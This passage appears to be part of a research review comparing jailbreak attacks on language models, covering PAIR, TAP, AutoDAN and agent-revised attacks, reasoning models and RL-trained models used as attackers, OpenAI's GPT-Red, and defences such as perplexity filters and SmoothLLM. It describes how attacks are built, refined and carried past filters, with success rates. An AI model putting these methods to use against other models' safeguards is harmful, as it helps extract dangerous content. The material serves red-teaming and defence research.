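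An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on small details of the code. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, and for one complicated attack the difference was 48.6 percentage points. A low score in a re-test may therefore mean that the attack was rebuilt incorrectly. The researchers guarded against this by comparing four rebuilt attacks with the originals by hand, but those four did not include PAIR or TAP.

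### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on the same ten models, with the same AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. Each attack kept its published settings, including its number of attempts, so budgets differed between attacks. PAIR was one of the two that used the most tokens.

| Target | Average success rate over 30 attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% |
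| GPT-4o | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% |

Qwen3-14B came out in 2025, as did GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, so a recent release date doesn't make a model hard to jailbreak.

Every attack, including PAIR and TAP, succeeded on at least 50% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. PAIR and TAP belong to a group of six attacks that use the target's replies to improve their prompts. The group's average success rate was 71.5% on GPT-4 and 26.8% on GPT-5.1. TAP scored 0% on GPT-5.1, so the other five attacks, including PAIR, averaged about 32%.

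On GPT-5.1, attacks that make many independent attempts averaged a 50.9% success rate, nearly twice that of attacks that use feedback. Fang and colleagues suggest that some models are easier to jailbreak with many tries than with step-by-step refinement. However, the group contains only five attacks, and two are variants of one method, JAIL-CON, which scored 94% and 90%. The other three averaged 23.5%, slightly less than the attacks that use feedback. The group's higher average is therefore due to JAIL-CON and is weak evidence about the effect of feedback.

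The averages also understate the risk from an attacker who can try several methods, since only one has to work. Half of the 30 attacks never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, but one that disguises the request as a puzzle succeeded 82% of the time, and another that embeds it in a report succeeded 51%.

### TAP against simple repetition

Luo and Han mainly studied defences, but they first measured 19 attacks on six undefended models. They allowed 80 queries per request for each attack that uses a language model to write its prompts. As a baseline, which the early papers on PAIR and TAP lacked, they also sent each plain request 80 times at a temperature of one and counted a success if any reply was harmful.

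| Target | Plain request, 80 tries | TAP, 80 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 98% | 75% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 17% |

On Vicuna, repeating the request worked better than using TAP. TAP clearly beat repetition on Llama-2 and GPT-4o, by 25 points on each. On Claude Sonnet 4, the newest of the six models, its advantage was eight requests out of 100, which could be due to chance. TAP still had the highest success rate on that model of the four attacks in its group. The success rate of ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it in one of a few fixed scenarios, fell from 87% on GPT-4o to 12% on Claude Sonnet 4.

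These figures may understate what TAP could do with better attacker and evaluator models. Luo and Han kept Vicuna-13B as the attacker, as in the original experiments, so a 2023 model wrote the prompts for a 2025 target. They also replaced GPT-4 with GPT-OSS-20B to score the replies, and TAP is very sensitive to its evaluator.

PAIR and TAP ranked differently in two studies of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024. Mia and colleagues ran both attacks with 50 AdvBench requests and checked the judge's verdicts by hand. TAP succeeded on 40% and PAIR on 22%. In *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests related to crimes under US law, PAIR did better than TAP. The replies it drew from the model scored high for harmfulness in every category of crime, while TAP was only moderately effective. The two studies used different requests and judges, and *LJ-Bench* graded how harmful the replies were instead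 of counting successes.

### Re-tests of AutoDAN and AdvPrompter

The genetic AutoDAN had the highest success rate, 76%, of the nine attacks that Mia and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B. GCG, once the closest to it in success rate, scored 0%. But much of AutoDAN's success may come from the human-written prompt it starts from. When Luo and Han sent the same model an unaltered DAN prompt up to five times per request, it worked on 57% of requests, compared with 16% for the plain request. They used different requests and a different judge from Mia and colleagues, so the 19-point gap between 57% and AutoDAN's 76% is only a rough estimate of what the genetic search adds.

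On stronger models, the same prompt succeeded for none of the requests to GPT-4o and 1% of those to Claude Sonnet 4, while the requests without it succeeded 7% and 5% of the time. Luo and Han suspect that safety training now covers such fixed personas. A genetic search that starts from a DAN prompt would therefore start from text that these models refuse more often than the plain request.

There is no direct evidence of how well AutoDAN works on commercial models because its search usually can't run on them. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) compares attacks on 11 models but tests AutoDAN only on the open ones. In the original AutoDAN experiments, prompts transferred from an open model had already failed almost completely on GPT-4.

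No one appears to have independently tested AdvPrompter on any model released in 2025 or 2026. *Jailbreak Foundry*, *RedDarwin* (a 2026 study that re-runs 47 attacks), *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* and Mia and colleagues' experiments all leave it out. The most recent independent result is probably the GASP paper's test on Llama-3.1-8B, run by the developers of a competing attack.

AdvPrompter is awkward to include in re-runs because its training uses the target model's output probabilities. The software that Fang and colleagues built, for instance, has no interface for reading them. AdvPrompter could still be tested on a recent model such as GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download and run to get those probabilities.

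Luo and Han tested a relative of AdvPrompter called AmpleGCG, a model trained to write unreadable suffixes like GCG's for each new request. With 15 attempts, it succeeded on 16% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 7% for the plain requests. On Claude Sonnet 4, both scored 5%. AdvPrompter's readable suffixes might transfer better, as they did to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but nobody seems to have tested this.

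### Letting an agent revise the attacks

A failed re-test shows that one version of an attack no longer works. In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether failed attacks could be repaired. They turned 47 published attacks into programs with a common format and tested each with 50 AdvBench requests on four models. They then gave the programs to a coding agent built on Kimi K3, a Chinese language model. The agent read the records of successful and failed attempts, changed the programs and ran them again. It could change how an attack wrote prompts, searched or handled the target's replies, but had to keep the attack's central mechanism.

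DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the judge, graded each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. Two people graded a sample of 100 replies and agreed with the judge on 95 and 96 of them. They counted slightly fewer successes, 42 and 45 against the judge's 47. One of the four targets was a later release of the same DeepSeek model, which may have affected that target's scores.

The table gives success rates in percent before and after revision. The last row averages the published scores for all 47 attacks.

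| Attack | Qwen3.7-Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6-Luna | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 16 → 22 | 4 → 0 | 48 → 68 | 6 → 0 | 18.5 → 22.5 |
| TAP | 8 → 92 | 12 → 96 | 96 → 86 | 14 → 92 | 32.5 → 91.5 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 10 → 2 | 4 → 0 | 34 → 8 | 6 → 0 | 13.5 → 2.5 |
| All 47 attacks | 17 → 53 | 14 → 52 | 39 → 71 | 5 → 13 | 18.8 → 47.3 |

Before revision, PAIR performed about as well as the average attack. All three methods had success rates below 20% on every model except DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This fits the low scores for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the other benchmarks.

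Revision helped 44 of the 47 attacks, but its effects on these three varied widely. TAP gained 59 points. PAIR gained four, although the agent made 358 calls to its language model while working on it, more than for any other attack and over twice the average. AutoDAN-Turbo lost 11 points, the largest drop of any attack.

The contrast between PAIR and TAP is strange, because PAIR is TAP without the branching and pruning. A more persistent or luckier agent could presumably have turned PAIR into something like the revised TAP. Ma and colleagues also found that some attacks kept improving when the agent revised them again. PAIR's 22.5% is therefore weak evidence that it can't be repaired.

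The averages after revision overstate the attacks' success, since the agent tuned each attack on the same requests and models used to score it. Ma and colleagues therefore froze the programs and tested the most successful ones on 50 requests from StrongREJECT's test set, using the four original models and three new ones. The revised TAP succeeded 81.7% of the time across all seven models. Among the new models, it succeeded 66% of the time on GLM-5.3 Flash and 80% on both Gemini-3.8-Flash and MiniMax M3. Most of the improvement evidently wasn't overfitting, but the original TAP wasn't included in this second test, so the exact gain from revising it is unknown for new requests.

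GPT-5.6-Luna resisted the individually revised attacks much better than the other three models did. Only five of the 47 attacks worked on more than half the requests, and their average success rate was 13%. The average rose to 62% for fifteen attacks that the agent made by combining two into one, although these too had the advantage of being developed on the same requests used to score them.

### What ten queries can do

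In their last experiment, Ma and colleagues let the agent choose from and adapt the whole collection of original and new attacks. It could send the target at most ten prompts per request. The agent succeeded on all 50 StrongREJECT requests to GPT-5.6-Sol, 92% of those to Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% of those to Gemini-3.8-Flash. On the first two models, its success rate after one query was higher than TAP's or AutoDAN-Turbo's after ten.

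The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage. A limit of ten queries can stop TAP before it finishes the second level of its tree, and TAP averaged more than ten queries on every model in its inventors' experiments. AutoDAN-Turbo depends on practice and does badly without much of it, but here it started with a library built from only 50 warm-up cases, far less practice than its inventors gave it. The re-test in *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) limits AutoDAN-Turbo in a similar way, with a library of 55 strategies that it learned from attacking Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model.

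The limit of ten queries per request also understates the resources the agent used. It covers only messages to the target, and the agent could use its own language model without limit. The agent also carried over what it had learned about each attack from one request to the next, so by the fiftieth request it could draw on the results of up to 490 earlier queries. Ma and colleagues add that the perfect score on GPT-5.6-Sol may be partly due to their use of GPT-5.6-Luna, a model from the same family, during development.

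A smaller experiment tried to separate the effect of the agent's skill from that of the attacks it had been given. With ten queries on Gemini-3.8-Flash and no attacks, the agent succeeded on 25% of requests. It succeeded on 50% with the 47 original attacks, and on 75% when it also had the revised and combined ones. The test used only 20 requests, so each increase amounts to five more successes. The published attacks still seem to have helped an agent that could adapt them, though most did badly when run as written.

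### Resistance to a method or to its prompts

Newer models may resist the PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN methods themselves, or only the kinds of prompt that the published versions write. In the second case, an attacker can recover much of the lost success by rewriting the attack.

Claims that a model resists PAIR or TAP need some care, because the target sees only the prompts. Whether any of those prompts works depends on the attacker model and its instructions as well as on the target, and most re-tests still use the 2023 instructions.

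Besides the low scores for old prompts, there is other evidence that newer models really are resistant. Luo and Han left the strongest commercial models out of their study because attacks almost never worked on them in pilot runs. They also note that a provider may apply stricter filters to an account after repeated violations, which would hurt any method that needs many attempts. Even after an agent had spent hours revising each of the 47 attacks, most hardly worked on GPT-5.6-Luna, and PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo didn't work at all.

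The revised TAP is the best evidence on the other side. Revising the attack raised its success rate from 14% to 92% on GPT-5.6-Luna and from 12% to 96% on GPT-OSS-120B, the model that had best resisted Fang and colleagues' 30 attacks. Both models could resist the published TAP, but not every attack built around its search. For TAP, at least, the second reading fits the evidence better.

But this result is weaker evidence about TAP's search than it seems, because the agent was free to rewrite almost everything around the search. The improvement could come mainly from new instructions or from ideas borrowed from other attacks. A success rate also doesn't show whether the revised prompts are still readable. Several of the strongest attacks in the collection encode the request instead of stating it in ordinary English, so the overall averages aren't success rates for readable jailbreaks.

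GPT-5.6-Sol also performed very differently in two tests. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four models for jailbreaks that would reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated cost of $14,000. They broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold. A few months later, Ma and colleagues' agent jailbroke GPT-5.6-Sol on every request within four queries.

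Both results can be right because the tasks were very different. FAR.AI looked for a jailbreak that works reliably across a dangerous subject, while the agent needed only one successful reply to each request and could use a different attack each time. StrongREJECT's requests also cover topics well beyond weapons and hacking, and GPT-5.6-Sol may have weaker safeguards on those topics.

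## Reasoning models and trained agents as attackers

Ma and colleagues' agent jailbroke models against which the published attacks had rarely succeeded, so the model running an attack may matter more than the procedure it follows. Early evidence was mixed, since PAIR's results depended heavily on its attacker model, but TAP did far better than PAIR with the same attacker. Researchers have since tried attackers that reason at length before writing, and have trained models specifically to attack.

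### Four reasoning models in conversation

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before each reply, which it can use to plan an attack. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave four such models a written instruction containing a harmful goal. For each of 70 harmful requests, each model then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets without further supervision, for a total of 25,200 messages. Unlike PAIR's target, these targets saw the whole conversation.

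GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored every reply from 0 to 5. The researchers reserved a 5 for instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow and counted only that score as a jailbreak.

The paper's headline success rate is 97.14%, which is 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted if any of the 36 attacker-target pairs produced a top-scoring reply, so this isn't the success rate of a typical pair. If every pair had an independent 9.4% chance on each request, the headline would be the same:

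$$1-(1-0.094)^{36} \approx 0.97.$$

The rates for single models are more informative. They are all whole multiples of 1/70, so they are almost certainly at-least-one counts too.

| Model | As attacker: broke at least one of nine targets | As target: broken by at least one of four attackers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% | – |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.1% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | 71.4% |
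| Qwen3-235B | 12.9% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | – | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | – | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | – | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | – | 32.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 2.9% |

The seven targets in the table average 52%, even with four attackers to choose from. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a top-scoring reply to only two requests.

The judging was fairly careful. The researchers scored 100 replies themselves, and their average scores agreed closely with the judges' (an intraclass correlation of 0.925, where 1 is perfect). But that figure covers the whole scale, including refusals, which are easy to score, so it is weaker evidence that a score of 5 was deserved. The three judges agreed only moderately on exact scores.

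### Did the reasoning matter?

In one of two controls, Hagendorff and colleagues sent the 70 requests directly. Even the most compliant target, DeepSeek-V3, gave a top-scoring reply to only three. The conversations therefore drew out replies that direct requests didn't.

For the other control, they gave the same instruction to DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before replying, and had it attack using a random subset of the requests. Only four of 900 replies got the top score. They conclude that reasoning is essential, but they tested only one attacker that doesn't reason. DeepSeek-V3's conversations also had a higher average harm score (0.89) than those of Qwen3-235B (0.55), which does reason but often revealed its plan to the target or confused its role with the target's. Reasoning evidently isn't enough, and it's still unclear whether an attacker needs it.

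The attackers' single instruction had to be detailed, because a brief order to jailbreak the target didn't work. The version that worked included suggested persuasive strategies and guidance on handling refusals, and the researchers had refined it through extensive pretesting. The attackers mostly used these strategies and added little of their own. PAIR's attacker depended on its written instructions in much the same way.

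### Success and the gap in capability

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) kept the attack procedures fixed and varied the models. They tested over 600 attacker-target pairs from 22 open attackers and 29 targets, including commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The attacks were PAIR, TAP, a persuasion attack and Crescendo, which escalates over several turns. They scored each pair by its best attack's ASR@25 on 50 HarmBench requests.

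They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Let $a$ and $t$ be the attacker's and the target's scores, as fractions. The capability gap is

$$\delta = \mathrm{logit}(a) - \mathrm{logit}(t), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so going from 0.90 to 0.95 counts for more than going from 0.50 to 0.55. For each target, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the gap to the logit of the success rate. The median line, leaving out a few early Llama models that fitted badly, was

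$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79.$$

When the attacker and target have equal scores, the predicted success rate is 31%. An attacker that scores 0.80 should succeed on 71% of requests to a target that scores 0.60. If the two models swap roles, the predicted rate drops to 8%. An attacker that scores 0.40 should succeed on only 1% of requests to a target that scores 0.85.

Panfilov and colleagues also used the line to forecast how well human attackers will do, assuming that a person would score 0.898. The forecast success rate is 31% against a target with the same score, 11% against one at 0.95 and 2% against one at 0.98. A decline against higher-scoring targets is plausible, but the figures are sensitive to small changes in score. Raising the target's score from 0.95 to 0.98 cuts the forecast to about a fifth, and a few faulty exam questions could shift a score by that much.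 The researchers acknowledge that an exam score is also a poor measure of a human attacker, who can reuse a trick on one request after another.

The targets' safety training also matters. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted, while later Llama models followed the general trend. The trend reflects how well developers typically protected models of a given capability, and a model with more safety training can resist attacks better than it predicts.

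In the same experiments, Crescendo did worse than PAIR and TAP with equal query budgets, and Panfilov and colleagues attribute its original success to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker. Changing PAIR's judge made almost no difference to ASR@25, though stronger judges were better at picking out the best prompt. Panfilov and colleagues scored every reply afterwards with a separate judge, which avoids the problem TAP had with a weak evaluator.

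The benefit of search also depends on the target model. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a single persuasive prompt with no feedback succeeded 7.6% of the time on Claude Fable 5.1, within one percentage point of the success rate of a full tree search. On Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the single prompt succeeded 3.0% and 0.4% of the time, respectively, and the search did much better.

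Newer work finds that stronger attackers also do better at prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the target reads while working for someone else. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents search for such instructions and share notes on what worked. The attacks worked better against every target when the agents ran on a more capable model. However, the hidden instructions asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, so the experiment didn't test whether the targets would refuse harmful requests.

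### A small attacker against o3

One result seems to contradict the capability gap. In *AutoRAN*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attacked o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model modified not to refuse. The attacker roughly outlines how it would carry out the request and fits the outline into a prewritten template. If the target refuses but shows its reasoning, the attacker revises the prompt to answer the concerns in that reasoning and tries again in a new conversation.

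AutoRAN succeeded on every request from three test sets within ten attempts, and its first prompt nearly always worked on o3. But the attacker model scored the replies itself, and a score of only 7 out of 10, which its scoring guide describes as a clear framework or method, counted as success. Liang and colleagues report that the attack stayed effective when outside models rescored the replies. Still, o4-mini gave top-scoring replies to only 34% of requests in Hagendorff and colleagues' stricter test, so part of AutoRAN's 100% success rate probably comes from its lower threshold.

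The human-written templates may explain much of the rest. The target's visible reasoning can't explain the results on o3, because the attacker rarely had a refusal to learn from.

### Training an attacker by reward

Panfilov and colleagues warn that their line may not hold for a weak model trained to attack. This training usually uses reinforcement learning. The attacker writes prompts, the target replies, a judge scores the replies, and training makes the prompts that led to high scores more likely.

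Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, used a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same request. If attempt $g$ earns reward $r_g$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its advantage is

$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If four attempts receive rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.35, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.7 and the others have −0.6. Training then makes the successful prompt more likely and the others less likely.

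The method, AdvGRPO, also rewards prompts that are coherent and stay faithful to the original request. AdvPrompter's objective had no term for faithfulness.

The table shows success rates on GPT-4.1 before and after training, with the same instructions and HarmBench's classifier as the judge.

| Attacker | Turns | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 15.8% → 72.5% | 29.0% → 69.5% |
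| Qwen2.5-7B | Up to 5 | 27.5% → 90.0% | 37.0% → 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Up to 5 | 59.1% → 90.0% | 60.0% → 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 1 | 0% → 79.1% | 0.5% → 71.0% |

Uncensored models without this training did much worse. A version of GPT-4o that no longer refused requests succeeded on only about 12% of them over several turns, although it must have been far more capable than the 7B model. With Crescendo's procedure, it reached 46% on AdvBench and 36% on HarmBench. Removing refusals from Qwen2.5-14B slightly lowered its AdvBench score, from 59.1% to 52.5%.

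General capability alone doesn't explain these results, since a small model trained to attack can beat a larger one that wasn't. The training also helped against targets besides GPT-4.1, with the 14B attacker jailbreaking three small models it hadn't encountered in training on 82% to 93% of requests.

### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which the target refuses every prompt, because all the rewards are the same. This is a serious problem with well-defended targets. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues got around it in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (October 2026) by starting with weakened copies of the target.

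They first fine-tuned the target to stop refusing. If $W_0$ is the target's original set of weights and $\Delta W$ the change made by fine-tuning, the copy at level $k$ has weights

$$W_k = W_0 + \frac{k}{K}\,\Delta W.$$

Training starts at $k = K$, where the target rarely refuses. Whenever the attacker's average score reaches 60 out of 100, $k$ falls by one, until the attacker faces the original target at $k = 0$. The researchers used $K = 5$. With $K = 2$, the last step was too large, and all three runs failed on the original target.

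The attacker was Qwen3.5-9B, and the targets were GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma-4-31B. The requests were for instructions on making chemical weapons, explosives or illegal drugs, and the researchers chose ones on which an attacker without reinforcement learning had failed thousands of times. After training on a single request, the attacker's chance of success per prompt ranged from under 1% to 50% on Gemma and from 26% to 61% on GPT-OSS. Training directly on the original target produced no successes in 11 of 12 cases.

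The curriculum helped less when one attacker trained on eight requests at once. These are the average success rates per prompt on 39 new requests:

| Training method | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Original target only | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Curriculum | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |

The propensity bound is an earlier method that samples replies from a weakened target and corrects the reward for how likely the original target is to give them. It did best here, although it had almost always failed on single requests. Direct training also worked well on GPT-OSS, probably because the easier requests in the set prepared the attacker for the harder ones.

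A training run cost about $50 for one request and $200 for eight. On new requests to Gemma, 44% of the attacker's prompts succeeded, so it would need an average of about 2.3 prompts per success, far fewer than PAIR usually needs. Building the weakened copies requires the target's weights, so nobody outside the company could train this way against a commercial model. The success rates also depend on a judge, GPT-OSS-120B, that was one of the targets. Five other judges agreed with 78% to 90% of its verdicts, and no human experts checked whether the instructions would work.

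### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Reinforcement learning tends to make an attacker's prompts more similar. Once one approach works more often than the others, it earns above-average rewards, so the attacker uses it more. The alternatives then appear less often in each group of sampled prompts and have fewer chances to earn a reward.

The success rate may not show that an attacker has become narrow. Burzyński and colleagues normally penalise the attacker for moving too far from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, two of three runs lost nearly all their randomness but scored about as well as before. A narrow attacker is a problem for a developer who wants to find many weaknesses, and a target can learn to refuse a single approach.

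Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods of making AdvGRPO's word choice more random, but it still relied on a few ways of framing the request. They suggest rewarding new strategies instead of new words.

Self-play, which trains the attacker and a defender at the same time, seems to work better. An approach stops working once the defender has learned to resist it. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), attackers trained this way kept producing varied prompts, while attackers trained alone ended up producing prompts in a few tight clusters, even when they started from varied examples.

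### GPT-Red

OpenAI has used self-play on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against many defenders at once. In each round:

1. The program picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker.
2. The attacker tries out prompts on the defender, reads the results and submits one final attack.
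3. The program checks that the attack stays within the rules and gives an invalid attack no reward.
4. The attacker earns a reward if the valid attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task.
5. Both models train on the result.

With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different weaknesses made it study each one. Successful attacks from an early version often failed against other defenders, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them to specific defenders.

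GPT-Red was trained mostly on prompt injection, but also on jailbreaks. For jailbreaks, the reward measures how close the reply comes to a maximally harmful answer. The program rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation, so unreadable text in the style of GCG would get no reward.

On scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red succeeded far more often than the human competitors. GPT-5.5 without GPT-Red's extra training roughly matched the humans when it had one attempt and couldn't query the target, and did better when it could. On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but made little progress beyond them. The two models started from the same weights, so this difference must come from the extra training.

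Wallace and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the PAIR paper, giving one attacker the same number of queries either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could learn from each result. The sequence had a higher success rate, and its lead grew with the number of queries. This is good evidence that refinement can help, but the attacker had richer feedback than PAIR's, including the defender's full output and often its token probabilities. Its task, making the defender break its developer's instructions, also isn't quite the same as a jailbreak.

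OpenAI gives no price for GPT-Red, but training it took about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red's training the largest published safety training run.

### Human work and overhead

| Attack | What people supply | Preparation | Access to the target | Messages to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Three templates with sample prompts | None | Text | Up to 90 |
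| AdvPrompter | Affirmative openings for 312 requests | 16 to 20 hours on two A100s | Output probabilities in training | One per attempt |
| Reasoning models in conversation | One long instruction, refined in pretests | None | Text | 10 per conversation |
| AutoRAN | Templates and revision strategies | None | Text, plus any visible reasoning | Up to 10 |
| AdvGRPO | Attack instructions and scoring guides | Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 | Text | 1 to 5 |
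| Curriculum of Models | Scoring guides and examples of compliance | $50 or $200 per run | Weights in training | One per attempt |
| GPT-Red | Training scenarios, rules and scoring guides | About as much computing as a GPT-5 model's reinforcement learning | Text, often output probabilities | A limited number of trials |

An attacker who uses a reasoning model doesn't need the program that PAIR runs around its model, but someone still has to write good instructions. In the trained attacks, much of the human work is deciding what to reward. Training is worthwhile only if the trained model is used on many prompts, as with AdvPrompter.

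### Attackers that refuse the task

An attacker model has safety training too, and may refuse to help with the attack. Panfilov and colleagues report that aligned models typically refuse, so they fine-tuned all 22 attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples before testing them.

The reasoning models in Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment needed no such treatment. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue on ethical grounds, but usually only after it had detected that the jailbreak had worked.

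Training can also stop an attacker model from refusing or censoring itself. Qwen3.5-9B at first recognised AdvGRPO's task as adversarial and censored itself, but this stopped after about ten training steps. But in Burzyński and colleagues' experiments, attackers trained on single requests with the propensity bound often kept refusing until the end of training. Fine-tuning the refusals away first didn't reliably help. In a test on one request, only one of three attackers fine-tuned this way found a jailbreak.

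Safety training therefore does little to stop anyone who can download an attacker model and change its weights. It can do more on a hosted model, where the provider controls the weights and can also watch for misuse. But an attacker can choose among providers, and Hagendorff and colleagues found three commercially available models that would do most of an attacker's work.

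## Filters, safety training and classifiers tested against readable attacks

Most of the attacks described so far targeted models with no filter. Readable prompts became attractive because perplexity filters catch gibberish, so this section starts with those filters.

### Perplexity filters

Chao and colleagues tested prompts from PAIR and GCG against two defences. One was a perplexity filter, which blocks any prompt with a higher perplexity than every plain JailbreakBench request. The other was SmoothLLM, which garbles copies of the prompt and takes a vote on the model's responses. The table gives success rates in percent. GCG's prompts for the two OpenAI models came from its search on Vicuna.

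| Target | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, perplexity filter | PAIR, SmoothLLM | GCG, no defence | GCG, perplexity filter | GCG, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88 | 81 | 39 | 56 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51 | 17 | 10 | 57 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 40 | 25 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

On Vicuna, readability worked as intended. The filter stopped nearly all of GCG's successes and only seven of PAIR's 88.

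PAIR's result against GPT-3.5 is unusual, because it lost 34 of its 51 successes. The filter scores only the prompt, regardless of the target, so either the prompts that beat GPT-3.5 were much less fluent than the others or something else changed between the two runs. Low fluency would be surprising, since a long passage of ordinary role-play usually has a lower perplexity than a short request. Chao and colleagues don't explain the drop, but a prompt that a person can read may still fail a perplexity filter.

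Liu and colleagues tested the genetic AutoDAN against a filter with a similar perplexity threshold, set from AdvBench requests. The filter didn't change the attack's success rates on Vicuna, Guanaco or Llama-2, and the unaltered DAN prompt also passed. GCG's success rate fell from 97.1% to 39.2% on Vicuna, from 98.1% to 40.6% on Guanaco and from 45.4% to zero on Llama-2.

That means far more GCG attacks on Vicuna survived the perplexity filter than in Chao and colleagues' test. The two tests used different requests and different sizes of Vicuna, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but the filter may be less reliable against GCG than it appears from Chao and colleagues' figures alone.

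### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM relies on a different weakness of GCG's suffixes, which is that they tend to stop working when a few characters change. The defence works as follows:

1. It makes several copies of the incoming prompt and changes a share of the characters in each at random. Chao and colleagues used ten copies and changed 10% of the characters.
2. It sends every copy to the target model.
3. It checks each reply for signs of a jailbreak and takes a majority vote.
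4. It returns one of the replies that agree with the majority.

The vote exaggerates the difference between fragile and sturdy prompts. If each garbled copy has a chance $\alpha$ of still jailbreaking the target, at least six of the ten copies succeed with probability

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\,\alpha^k (1-\alpha)^{10-k}.$$

A prompt that still works after garbling 70% of the time gets past the vote 85% of the time, compared with only 5% for a prompt that still works 30% of the time.

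SmoothLLM more than halved PAIR's success on Vicuna, and on all four models it stopped more of PAIR's prompts than the perplexity filter did. PAIR's prompts should be fairly resistant to character changes, since a few typos don't hide the meaning of a story, and typos had even helped Shen and colleagues revive an old DAN prompt. SmoothLLM may still work partly because changing 10% of the characters alters about 41% of five-letter words, which is enough to confuse a small model about any request.

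Harmless prompts get the same treatment, and Chao and colleagues' test doesn't measure how much worse the answers to them get. The target also has to write ten replies for every prompt, which takes more computing.

Chao and colleagues used PAIR to find all these prompts on undefended models, then tested the successful ones on the defended versions. An attacker could instead run PAIR directly against a defended model, and PAIR would treat a blocked prompt as a refusal and rewrite it. The success rates in the table are therefore probably lower than PAIR could reach against either defence.

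### Training the target on the attacker's prompts

A fast attacker model can also produce training data for the defence. Paulus and colleagues used the AdvPrompter they had trained against Mistral-7B to write 2,000 adversarial prompts. They paired each prompt with a refusal and fine-tuned Mistral on the pairs for one pass. They did the same for Vicuna-7B with its own AdvPrompter.

| Target | ASR@6, before | ASR@6, after | ASR@1, before | ASR@1, after | General knowledge, before | General knowledge, after |
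|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 81.8% | 3.8% | 43.3% | 0.9% | 47.1% | 46.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 93.3% | 1.9% | 58.7% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 59.1% |

The success rates are for 104 validation requests that AdvPrompter did not train on, so 1.9% is two requests. The last two columns are scores on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and they hardly changed.

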